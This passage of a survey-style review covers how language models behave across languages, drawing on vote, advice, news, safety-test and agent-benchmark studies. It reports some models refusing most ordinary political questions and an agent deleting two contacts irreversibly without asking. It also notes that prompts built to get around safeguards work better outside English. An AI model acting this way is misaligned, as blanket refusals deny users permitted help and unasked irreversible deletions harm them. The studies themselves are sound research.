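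Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, asked people and five open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, to judge how offensive a text was or which emotion it expressed, giving both groups the same reworded instructions. People's answers changed significantly in five of nine comparisons for offensiveness and three of nine for emotion. Some rewordings changed the task itself, such as by asking for a rating on a seven-point scale instead of a choice from five labels. But just reversing the order of the labels affected people's ratings of offensiveness, and typing errors in the labels affected their choice of emotion.

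Li and colleagues conclude that both changes affect people less than models. They measured how far the answers to each new version were from the answers to the original, on a scale where 0 means identical. The average distance was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but the human figure is probably inflated because it is based on 10 answers per text instead of 100. The distances varied much less between versions for people (a standard deviation of 0.03) than for models (0.14), which suggests that the wording affected people's answers less.

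But the study can't settle the second step of the argument. Each person saw only one version of a task, so the results compare groups and don't show whether any one person would contradict themselves. The questions also have no single right answer. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models generally changed their labels more between prompts when human coders disagreed about the text, although the pattern varied by model. A changed label may therefore reflect an ambiguous text more than a failure to understand it.

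Intuitions about how people would behave can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had taken models' good results with irrelevant instructions as a sign that models don't process instructions as people do. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues gave people such instructions, and the participants ignored them and did the task well too.

### Having an ability and showing it

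*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines a general form of the argument. On this argument, a model that has an ability should succeed on every kind of task for which that ability is enough, so if it fails on one kind, we should be less confident that it has the ability. The paper compares this to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect that the student had memorized the answers.

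Their first reply is to distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A failure counts strongly against the ability only if nothing else explains it equally well. For instance, models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens, not as letters. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a child may fail a test of understanding other people's beliefs because she misunderstood the question.

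Grzankowski and colleagues also point to mistakes that people make without lacking the ability in question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a surgeon says "that boy is my son" after the boy's father has died. The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother, and models gave it even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died instead. In both cases, a familiar pattern seems to trigger the answer before the changed detail is taken into account.

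*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that the distinction doesn't fit language models. People struggle with sentences like "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" because their working memory is limited, and more time helps them. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change a model's behavior on such sentences. That may be true of grammar, but extra computation helps models with other tasks, such as recalling the facts in ECLeKTic.

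The objection still matters because if any failure can be blamed on performance, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. Blaming performance is convincing only when a specific obstacle is named and removing it restores the right answer. Ohmer and colleagues did this for one obstacle in 2023. GPT-3.5 scored 48% on the German version of XNLI but 65% after translating the instructions and sentences into English, so it could do many of the tasks it had failed in German. These results show that its answers depended on form, but not that it lacked the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

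How much inconsistency matters depends on what "understanding" means. If it requires giving the same answer to every version of a question that one can translate, GPT-3.5 clearly fell short, but Pierre and many survey respondents might too. A looser standard allows occasional failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that no single threshold for robustness applies to all tasks. A model that misjudges some sentence pairs may still be reliable for a narrow job, but those errors are stronger evidence against a general grasp of language.

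### Surface patterns or uneven access?

Skeptics can accept that models do more than repeat memorized text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the more sophisticated skeptical position, that models do well on tasks close enough to their training examples and fail unpredictably further away. A traveler who has memorized a series of turns can reach the station as reliably as one who knows the city, until a street is closed. On this view, a model fails on a reworded question for the same reason the first traveler gets lost.

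Some results depend on how familiar a task is, and these support the skeptics. *Large Language Models* (2024) cites a model that could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. Someone who understands the arithmetic can do both, although the second problem isn't a reformulation of the first. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), seven models defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to apply a concept they had just defined. A person who gives a good definition can usually apply it, so a test built for people may overestimate a model's understanding.

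The claim that models simply memorize is harder to defend. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models were no more consistent across paraphrases of sentences from their training data than across paraphrases of unseen sentences. The paper nevertheless concludes that the models lack a robust understanding of cause and effect.

On the other side, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. A more modest claim is enough to explain inconsistency. Models may hold much of their knowledge in a form that several languages share, but reach it more easily from some wordings than from others. Similar internal activity across languages suggests that the form is shared. Evidence of uneven access comes from cases where help restored correct answers without supplying them. English translations did this for Qwen3-4B in Swahili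 mathematics, and naming the source language did it for Gemini 2.0 Flash on ECLeKTic.

Random variation around a correct answer would also fit this view, but it doesn't easily explain the results for GPT-3.5. Ohmer and colleagues used a temperature of 0.25 in 2023, which raises each token's probability to the fourth power and rescales the results. If the model favored "yes" over "no" by 80% to 20%, it would answer "yes" 99.6% of the time. If German lowered the preference to 67%, it would still do so 94% of the time. Lower confidence alone would therefore rarely change an answer, so in most of the disagreements the model must have favored different answers in the two languages. However, the researchers used only one wording per language. The preferred answer might be the same in both languages if they averaged over many wordings.

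Ohmer and colleagues argue that when a model makes the same mistake in two languages, this suggests a shared representation, because the model is unlikely to have learned the mistake separately in each. GPT-3.5 was less consistent when its original answer was wrong, so they infer that it had learned at least some of its correct answers separately.

Their figures also show that the model's errors overlap heavily between languages. On PAWS-X, the model was wrong on 24% of the German translations overall, but on 67% of the translations of pairs it got wrong in English. Shared knowledge is only one possible reason. Some pairs are hard in any language, and the model answers "yes" too often in both languages, which also makes its answers match.

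The skeptical view would be hard to defend if a model could use new facts in languages and wordings far from those in which it learned them. Researchers could test this by teaching a large current model invented facts in English only, then asking about them in unusually phrased Swahili. The small models trained by Gaber and colleagues did poorly, which favors the skeptics, but that experiment made transfer harder than ordinary training does. Surface matching would also be a poor explanation if changing a model's internal representation of a fact changed its answer in every language.

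The idea of uneven access would be hard to defend if a model still gave different answers after receiving a correct translation, a hint about the source language and many attempts in varied wordings. Its defenders would need to say beforehand which of these should help and by how much. Even the best method tested by Diskind and colleagues left many ECLeKTic questions wrong, and nobody has shown that the models had the knowledge to answer them.

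## Deployed assistants and safety tests in several languages

Most of the tests so far have an answer key. People also ask assistants for opinions, advice and news, for which there is often no answer key, and each user sees only the answer in their own language. Researchers audit a finished model or product by giving it the same requests in several languages and comparing the replies, without access to the model's internals.

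### Swiss votes in four languages

The Swiss government publishes a booklet on every national vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine leading models of early 2026 the short summaries of 48 votes held since March 2021 and told them to answer only yes or no. The official texts in each language reduce the risk of translation errors, although the title and date of each vote stayed in German. The table gives percentages for six of the models.

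| Model | Same answer in all languages | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8 | 50 | 46 | 50 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3 | 45 | 52 | 51 | 46 |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3 | 6 | 17 | 10 | 13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3 | 65 | 54 | 94 | 58 |
| Mistral Large | 50.0 | 17 | 19 | 38 | 82 |

GPT-5.4 changed its answer on one vote and Claude on three, which is too close to rank them. Grok and Qwen have the same score, but Grok nearly always votes no, so its answers would often match across languages by chance. If each model had answered at random in each language, with the same shares of yes and no as in its real answers, Grok's answers would have matched on about 61% of votes and Qwen's on about 12%.

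Barmettler found statistically reliable differences between languages only for Llama and Mistral. Llama's differences came mainly from its many yes votes in Italian. For these two models, language mattered more than the amount of information. When the models received longer versions of the booklets, they kept their answers on 81% to 96% of votes. But each language had only one version of the instructions, so a single Italian phrase could have influenced all of Llama's Italian answers, as the wording of the XNLI instructions influenced GPT-3.5's answers.

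The consistency figures leave out refusals, which makes Mistral look more consistent than it was. It refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so its score compares only three languages on about 20 of the 48 votes. On the other 28, it voted yes 23 times and no 5 times in Romansh. In German it voted yes on only 8 of the 48 votes, so its answers in all four languages can match on at most 13 votes (8 yes and 5 no). If a refusal counts as a different answer, Mistral's consistency falls from 50% to 27% or less.

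Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't in the table because it refused 98% of the short German questions. It refused 54% of the Romansh ones, and only 13% of the German ones when it received the full booklet. A Romansh speaker could therefore get an answer where a German speaker got none, and a score based only on answered questions would not show this difference.

French-speaking and German-speaking Switzerland often vote differently, but the differences between the models' French and German answers did not follow those regional differences. The test therefore found no sign that the models were repeating the opinions of each language's speakers, although a test with 48 votes would miss a moderate relation almost half the time.

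GPT-5.4's German answers matched the actual result of 97.9% of the votes. It may have memorized the results from news reports, which would also make its answers agree across languages. Barmettler found no significant drop on votes held after a model's release, but the two models with published figures, neither of them GPT-5.4, had only eight such votes each.

### Advice and tone

Yes-or-no answers are only a small part of what assistants write. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, 2026) sent 12 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in English, French, German, Italian, Romanian and Spanish, three times each. The French responses averaged 266 words and the German ones 205. Some of this difference comes from spelling, since German writes many compounds as one word. "Learning rate", for example, is "Lernrate" in German and "taux d'apprentissage" in French. The word counts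 therefore don't show that French users received more information.

The differences in content are more informative. When a user asked for emotional support, the responses in every language recommended professional help, but only the German ones gave a crisis line number. When a user asked how to honor an elderly relative who had died, the Romanian responses did not mention Orthodox customs such as the *parastas*, a memorial service. Baluta, a former examiner at a US government language school, rated all the responses alone, and with only three per language, the results could vary a lot between runs. The paper also describes the Spanish responses to one ambiguous request inconsistently, as going straight to advice in the results but asking for more context in the discussion.

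Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, tested five small and mid-sized open models on 20 questions asking for advice on subjects such as health and business. Each model answered every question ten times in each of six languages. A model judge gave the answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower scores than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. To check whether the judge was biased against Hindi, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher, so at least part of the gap came from the content of the answers. Their significance test is less convincing, because repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence.

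Anthropic studied 309,815 real conversations with three Claude models in July 2026 to compare the values Claude expresses in the 20 languages people use most on its website. The study, summarized in *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and most inclined to correct details and ask for evidence in English and Russian. A Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who show Claude the same business plan could therefore form different opinions of it.

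The researchers reduced the values to four scales, such as warmth versus rigor. According to The Decoder, these scales account for about 15% of the variation left between conversations after the adjustments. That is not the share due to language, which could be much smaller. Real conversations also differ in ways that statistical adjustment may miss, so they can't replace a test that asks the same question in every language.

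### News answers in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants 30 shared questions in May and June 2025 and rated 2,709 responses. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of responses, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its responses, compared with 30% to 37% for the others.

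In its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU states that this happens "regardless of language or territory". Every broadcaster found significant problems, but the share of responses with one ranged from 26% to 67%. Each broadcaster rated about 120 responses, so chance would typically move a rate of 45% by about 9 points either way, too little to explain the whole range.

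The study still can't rank the languages, and the researchers warn in the report that they did not design it for such comparisons. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own news where possible, so the results also depend on how much news it publishes and how easily the assistants can find that news. Journalists in some countries may also have judged more strictly than those in others. Comparing the German-language broadcasters with one another, or the French-language ones, would help show how much the rates vary within one language.

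Responses in English included links to sources more often than responses overall. This result depends less on judgement, because a program can check whether a response contains a link. In another example from the report, Canadian journalists asked ChatGPT in French whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, and it described the trade war as aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico. When Belgian journalists asked Perplexity in Dutch, it described the trade war as aimed mainly at the European Union. The assistant, the language and the preferred news source all differed, so nobody can tell which of them changed the answer.

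### When answers ought to differ

A Belgian reader may well want to know about European tariffs first, so a different answer isn't necessarily an error. Tipping is a simpler case. In an example from *DEFT* (2026), a fine-tuning paper, a model asked how much to tip a taxi driver answered 15% to 20%, although the question named no country. After training with the paper's method, the model began by explaining that the amount depends on the region. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) has a test item whose correct answer is that people in China see tipping as demeaning, while two of the three wrong answers call it a sign of respect. Giving the same answer in English and Chinese can therefore be a mistake, depending on what the user asked.

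| Request in English and in Chinese | If the answers match | If the answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| "Do people tip taxi drivers in Shanghai?" | Both are right or both are wrong | At least one is wrong |
| "How much should I tip a taxi driver?" | Good if the answer covers different countries or asks where the user is | Each may suit most speakers of that language, but not an English speaker in Shanghai |

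An assistant should therefore adapt its answer to the place, and the language is only a clue to the place. *Beyond translation*, an article from the Swiss university EPFL, describes the opposite error, in which an assistant answers a question about local traffic rules in fluent Greek but bases the answer on British law. The assistant would still pass a consistency test if its English answer were also based on British law.

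In the audits, Claude's responses included a crisis line in German but not in some other languages. This is an inconsistency, but the fault is in the responses that left the number out. The German number is useful only in Germany, and German speakers in Austria or Switzerland need a different one. The Romanian advice on mourning was so generic that it would score well for consistency. Differences between languages are harder to justify for the Swiss models, since a ballot measure is the same for German-speaking voters in Zurich and Italian-speaking voters in Lugano.

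Researchers disagree about how far answers to medical questions should differ between languages. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) distinguishes two positions. The first is that correct medical answers depend on scientific evidence and should be the same in every language. Most multilingual medical benchmarks are based on this assumption. Two of them use translations of a Spanish licensing exam and keep the Spanish doctors' answers without consulting doctors elsewhere. Supporters also argue that a wrong or incomplete answer can endanger a patient in any language.

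According to the second position, good advice depends partly on local guidelines, resources and customs. US guidelines for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, use a tool with about ten variables to estimate the risk of fractures, while the tool used in German-speaking countries has more than 50. Bui and colleagues also describe an evaluation of a chatbot that gives Indian women information on reproductive health. On HealthBench, a benchmark with Western standards, the chatbot lost points because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the US and its breastfeeding advice did not mention US federal law.

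Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the US to choose between the two positions. On average across the countries, 61% of researchers who work on language technology and 54% of medical professionals preferred the same answer in every language, but only 19% of anthropologists did. Among the medical professionals, support was 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the US.

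One of the survey's two options was adaptation to "the cultural framework of the language used", which equates language with place. But Spanish speakers in Madrid, rural Mexico and Buenos Aires have different health systems. A doctor who wants advice to follow the guidelines of the patient's country, whatever language the patient speaks, would have found neither option quite right.

How a drug works in the body doesn't depend on the country, but the recommended age for a screening test may. According to Bui and colleagues, no benchmark yet separates these two kinds of medical question, and no study has tested which approach leads to better results for patients. Until a benchmark does separate them, multilingual medical scores may count some locally correct answers as errors.

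### Does safe behavior in English carry over?

Developers mostly use English when they train models to refuse dangerous requests, so governments have begun to test whether models also refuse them in other languages. An international network of AI safety institutes runs joint tests of this. According to Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, the first joint test ran Llama 3.1 405B on ordinary benchmarks such as GSM8K. It showed that testing in several languages was possible but that the institutes needed to agree on methods.

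Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report on the second test in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Singapore led the test, which covered two 2024 models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, including English, French, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. People then judged whether each response was acceptable.

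On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 points. Both models did worst on prompts meant to get around their safeguards, especially outside English. On privacy, however, English was 8 points behind the best language for one model and 14 points behind for the other.

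These figures need to be read carefully for languages a model handles poorly. Responses in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili more often contained invented or meaningless text. Such a response gives no dangerous help, but it doesn't show that the safeguards worked. The institutes therefore added a "not applicable" category for borderline cases.

Human raters and a model judge disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These rates are as large as the gaps between languages, so a test that relied on the judge alone could have hidden a gap or created one. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

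The right response in a safety test can also depend on local law. In one prompt, copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* counted as a copyright violation. The Canadian team that rated the Cantonese responses pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model had no reason to refuse there.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, discusses the most serious risks in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The brief contains no test results of its own, but reports that evaluations for these risks are mostly in English and that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

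English-only tests could also underestimate what a model can do, since some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages. *INCLUDE-2.0* makes this plausible, as it found that models recalled local facts better in the local language. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends measuring how much a model's help adds to what a person could already find in the same language. It also recommends checking model judges separately in each language and publishing results by language instead of one overall score. Such tests are hard to set up because they need experts in the danger who are also fluent in the language, and there are few of them.

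### Changing products and hidden causes

The brief also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because a failure outside English may come from the model or from the filters a company adds to it. The audits rarely separate the two. Barmettler and Baluta tested the models through programming interfaces, without the instructions and search tools of a consumer product. The broadcasters tested complete products, so they couldn't tell whether a bad answer came from the model or from its web search. Gemini's refusals in the Swiss test seem to come from a filter triggered by short political questions, but Gemini's training could also cause them.

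Companies also change their products without warning. In the BBC's part of the news study, the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of testing. Newer models, better search and changes to the test could have contributed. An outside audit is out of date as soon as the company replaces the model, and Anthropic has already followed Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5.5.

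Repeating an audit regularly would show how a product changes, but a larger audit would also need more different questions. The studies of votes, advice and news used 48, 12, 20 and 30, and asking the same questions more often does not make them more representative of what people ask. Companies have millions of real conversations to study, but outsiders usually can't check the results because the conversations are private.

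## Agents given the same job in other languages

An agent may send an email, change a calendar or buy something, and each step builds on the last, so one misread word can lead to a wrong purchase. Exam scores are a poor guide to how often such errors happen. Claude Opus 5.5 keeps over 98% of its English score on Global-MMLU in Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. The older Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of simulated phone tasks in English but an average of 73.6% in ten other languages, most of them high-resource.

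### Why an agent test is hard to translate

Unlike an exam question, which contains everything that has to be translated, an agent test is a working program with several parts, including the user's request, a database, tools and a grader that compares the result with the expected one. Names have to match across these parts. Suppose the English request is to book a table at the Blue Terrace. If a translator writes "La Terraza Azul" in the request but leaves "Blue Terrace" in the database, a search for the Spanish name finds nothing. If the request and the database match but the grader still expects the English name, the agent fails the test even though it booked the right table.

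In *BabelArena*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe BabelFlow, a procedure meant to prevent such breaks. A coding agent first runs the original test and lists every piece of text the program reads, along with everywhere else the same text must appear. Identifiers, tool names and dates stay as they are. A second model translates ordinary prose freely, but translates each product or city name once and reuses that version everywhere. Three more models then run the original and translated tests side by side and report differences. People decide which reports are correct and send the faults back for repair.

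The researchers tried three methods on 40 tasks, which they translated into Chinese. A broken reference is a name that no longer matches across the parts of the test.

| Method | Tasks with a broken reference (%) | Tasks where tools or grader behaved differently (%) | Relative token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each text translated separately | 20.0 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Names translated once and reused | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.78 |
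| Full BabelFlow | 2.5 | 0.0 | 3.35 |

The number of tasks with broken references fell from eight to three and then to one. With so few tasks, the drop from three to one could be luck, but the overall drop is large. If a fifth of the translated tasks were impossible, an agent that solves 80% of tasks in English would lose 16 points, which is as large as many of the gaps reported for agents. The check covers only Chinese, which translation models handle well, so it doesn't show how many faults remain in languages such as Khmer or Lao.

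### A simulated phone in eleven languages

*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta, 2026) translates 640 tasks from GAIA2, a test in which an agent operates a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. The tasks cover four abilities: carrying out instructions, searching for information, adapting to changes, and noticing ambiguous requests. Gemma 4 31B translated the requests, the phone's contents and the expected actions, using a list of fixed names. The grader compares the agent's changes to the phone with the expected ones, and a model judge marks free text such as emails.

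The table gives pass@3, the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, for seven agents. The last column is calculated from the paper's results.

| Agent | English | Average of ten languages | Gap (points) | Share of English score kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 | 86 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 | 82 |
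| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 | 86 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 | 81 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 | 67 |

For Claude, the gap depends on how many attempts must succeed. It is 14.0 points for a single attempt, 9.1 when at least one of three must succeed (pass@3), and 17.5 when all three must (pass^3). Claude solved about 57% of the tasks in all three attempts in English, but 40% in the other languages. Someone who asks once in Turkish is therefore worse off than the pass@3 figures suggest. For most of the other agents, extra attempts did little to close the gap.

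More reasoning didn't remove the gap either. At the highest effort setting tested, Claude's average gap in Italian, Japanese and Turkish was still 7.8 points, compared with 9.2 at the next setting down.

Most agents did worst in Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin. Japanese and Mandarin have plenty of training text, so a shortage of it is an unlikely cause. Part of the problem is that the same name can appear in two scripts. Claude would search for a person's name in Chinese characters when the phone stored it in Latin letters, sometimes after noting both forms in its reasoning. Caciolai and colleagues estimate that this mismatch lowers pass@3 by about 2 points in these three languages. The mismatch can't be the main cause of Claude's gap, because Claude averaged the same 71.4% in Mandarin as in German and Italian, which use the Latin alphabet.

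### More reading and fewer changes

One study compared how Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi did the same phone tasks in different languages. Outside English, all three used a larger share of their tool calls to look things up and a smaller share to change anything on the phone. The share that made changes fell from 32.1% to 29.9% for Claude, from 30.5% to 28.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 29.3% to 28.0% for Kimi.

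The models showed no common pattern in their total number of calls. GPT-5.4 made 21.6% more calls in other languages than in English, but the increase was no larger on tasks it newly failed than on tasks it still solved. Claude made an average of 11 fewer calls than in English on tasks where it did worse, and 3.6 more on the others, which suggests that it often stopped too early.

For each failed attempt, Caciolai and colleagues also recorded the first check it did not pass. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each kind of failure occurred outside English.

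| First failed check | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of tool calls | +10.6 | +5.3 | +5.7 |
| Faulty text in a message or reply | +6.2 | +3.4 | +3.5 |
| Wrong quantity | +0.04 | −0.33 | +0.06 |
| All failures | +17.0 | +9.3 | +11.1 |

The agents therefore lost points mainly by taking too many or too few actions and by writing unsatisfactory replies, while numerical errors hardly increased. But the table counts only the first check an attempt fails, so an attempt with the wrong number of calls could also contain a numerical error that isn't counted. The check on the number of calls is also strict. An agent that forgets a guest, then deletes the calendar event and creates it again, fails for making too many changes even though the final calendar is correct.

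### The model, the translation or the grader?

To find out what causes the gap, the researchers examined Claude's failed attempts in other languages at tasks it had solved in English. A diagnosing agent compared the log of each failed attempt with the log of a successful English attempt. It attributed the failure to the translation if the translated text had changed what the right action was, to the grader if it had rejected a right action, and to the model otherwise. The researchers sampled tasks that Claude never solved in the other language separately from those it solved in some attempts, then weighted each group by its number of failed attempts.

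| Tasks in the other language | Translation (%) | Grading (%) | Model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 59 | 8 | 33 |
| Solved in some attempts | 12 | 13 | 75 |
| Both, weighted | 34.5 | 10.1 | 55.4 |

The difference between the groups makes sense, since a task with a broken translation fails every time, while a careless mistake may happen only once. Five linguists confirmed 128 of 140 diagnoses, but they saw the proposed cause before deciding, which makes agreement more likely. For Japanese, they confirmed only 15 of 22.

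The 55.4% applies to individual failed attempts and shouldn't be combined with the gaps at pass@3. Only tasks that Claude never solved lower its pass@3, and translation faults are the most common cause of those failures. The paper's counts allow a rough estimate of their effect. Across 6,056 pairs of a task and a language, Claude solved 82.7% at least once in English and 74.5% in the other language, a gap of 8.2 points. (The figure differs slightly from 9.1 because these counts leave out tasks with too few valid attempts.) It solved 435 of the pairs in every English attempt but never in the other language, and the researchers blame the translation for 59% of these. For another 382, which it solved in only some English attempts, they blame it for 16%. Together that makes

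0.59 × 435 + 0.16 × 382 ≈ 318 pairs,

or 5.2% of the total. If Claude could solve all of these after better translation, its gap at pass@3 would shrink from about 8 points to 3. Translation faults may therefore account for most of Claude's pass@3 gap, although the model is to blame for most of its failed attempts.

The researchers estimate that faulty translation made 6.4% of all pairs unsolvable, so it can explain at most 6.4 points of Qwen3.6 35B's 18.4-point gap.

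Claude did worse in the other language on 1,798 pairs and better on 720. Many of the 720 are probably due to run-to-run variation, and a similar number of the 1,798 may be too. The diagnosis covered only failures outside English, so some of the errors it attributed to the model must be ones Claude would also make if someone repeated the English request. Those errors are real, but the language didn't cause them. Diagnosing repeated and reworded English requests in the same way would show how common they are.

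### One request, two contacts

One task shows how hard it can be to tell a translation fault from a model's mistake. The user writes "Delete my contact from the US", but the phone contains two American contacts. The agent should notice that "contact" is singular, ask which one the user means, and delete neither contact until the user answers.

Claude did this in all three English attempts and two of the three Spanish ones. In the other Spanish attempt, it found only one of the contacts. It failed all nine attempts in Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian. These languages have no articles and don't have to mark the plural, so the translated request can also mean "delete my contacts from the US". Claude detected no conflict and deleted both contacts, which can't be undone.

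Caciolai and colleagues classify this as a translation fault because the translation drops the clue in the English sentence. A translator could have kept it by writing "the one contact". But a Japanese user might well phrase the request as the translation does, and a careful assistant would ask before deleting two contacts on an ambiguous instruction. Fixing the translation would raise the test score without helping that user.

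Other cases are clearer. One task was to find calendar events with titles beginning with "Research". The Spanish version translated "titles" as *cargos*, which means job titles, so Claude filtered people by their jobs and found nothing. In another Spanish task, the judge rejected an email for misspelling a name as "Dupon", although Claude had correctly written "Dupont".

### Does the gap shrink with size?

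The researchers also tested four sizes of Qwen3.5 and concluded that the gap doesn't close as models grow. Three of the four are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded. The average and the last column are calculated from the paper's results for each language.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | English | Average of ten languages | Gap (points) | Share of English score kept (%) |
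|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B | 3B | 17.8 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 55 |
| 122B | 10B | 19.7 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 62 |
| 27B | 27B | 27.5 | 17.1 | 10.4 | 62 |
| 397B | 17B | 31.6 | 18.8 | 12.7 | 60 |

The gap grows from 8.1 points in the first row to 12.7 in the last, but the English score also rises by three quarters. A model that solves only 17.8% of tasks in English can't drop by many points in other languages, as with the smallest models on MuBench. The smallest model keeps about 55% of its English score and the largest about 60%, so by that measure the largest loses slightly less.

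The rows are ordered by average score, not size. In order of active parameters, the gaps are 8.1, 7.5, 12.7 and 10.4. With only four models and such an uneven pattern, we can't tell whether the gap grows or shrinks with size. The models also score low on these tasks in every language. Claude Opus 4.7 solved about 71% of single attempts in English, and its score in the other languages was about 80% of its English score. More capable agents may therefore lose proportionally less, though Claude differs from Qwen in much more than size.

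### Twenty-three languages and five newer models

Kuang and colleagues used BabelFlow to build BabelArena, which has 699 tasks in each of 23 languages. The tasks come from four existing tests and include ordering food, planning trips, shopping and customer service. They also translated the tool descriptions, which OmnilingualGAIA2 leaves in English. For each language group, the next table gives the average percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt and the percentage solved in all three attempts. The low-resource group consists of Belarusian, Burmese, Eastern Panjabi, Kazakh, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Telugu.

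| Model | Single attempt, high-resource | Single attempt, medium-resource | Single attempt, low-resource | All three, high-resource | All three, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 48.1 | 44.8 | 34.3 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 34.3 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 27.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3 | 43.9 | 36.8 | 26.3 | 21.9 |

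On single attempts, the models score 5.7 to 9.5 points lower in the low-resource group than in the high-resource group. These drops look smaller than those in OmnilingualGAIA2, which doesn't include any of these eight languages. The gap between English alone and the low-resource languages could be larger, because the high-resource score averages English with six other languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Arabic.

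Translation quality may account for some of the loss. On a scale from 1 to 5, samples of the translations averaged 4.28 in the high-resource languages, 4.02 in the medium-resource ones and 3.91 in the low-resource ones. Human experts rated the high-resource samples, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the rest. As with MuBench, these averages don't show how many translations changed a task.

To see how the agents failed, the researchers had Gemini 3.7 Flash label 1,600 failed attempts at ordering and travel tasks in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. Wrong or incomplete results were the most common failure in every language. In Thai and Tamil, a larger share of failures came from misusing tools or repeating steps without progress. Only 3% to 5% of each model's failures were explicitly about language, such as giving a tool a value in the wrong language. Language may have caused more of them, because an agent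 that misreads a Tamil request may appear to have just used the wrong tool.

### The cost of the same job

Even when an agent succeeds, it can use more resources in another language. The next table compares the five models' resource use in other languages with their use in English on the same ordering and travel tasks, giving the lowest and highest ratios among the models. The fixed text consists of the instructions, tool descriptions and first request.

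| Resource | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's turns | 0.86–1.05 | 0.95–1.08 | 0.97–1.16 |
| Tokens in the fixed text | 1.14–1.31 | 1.23–1.53 | 1.89–2.51 |
| All input tokens | 0.78–1.23 | 0.96–1.45 | 1.69–2.06 |
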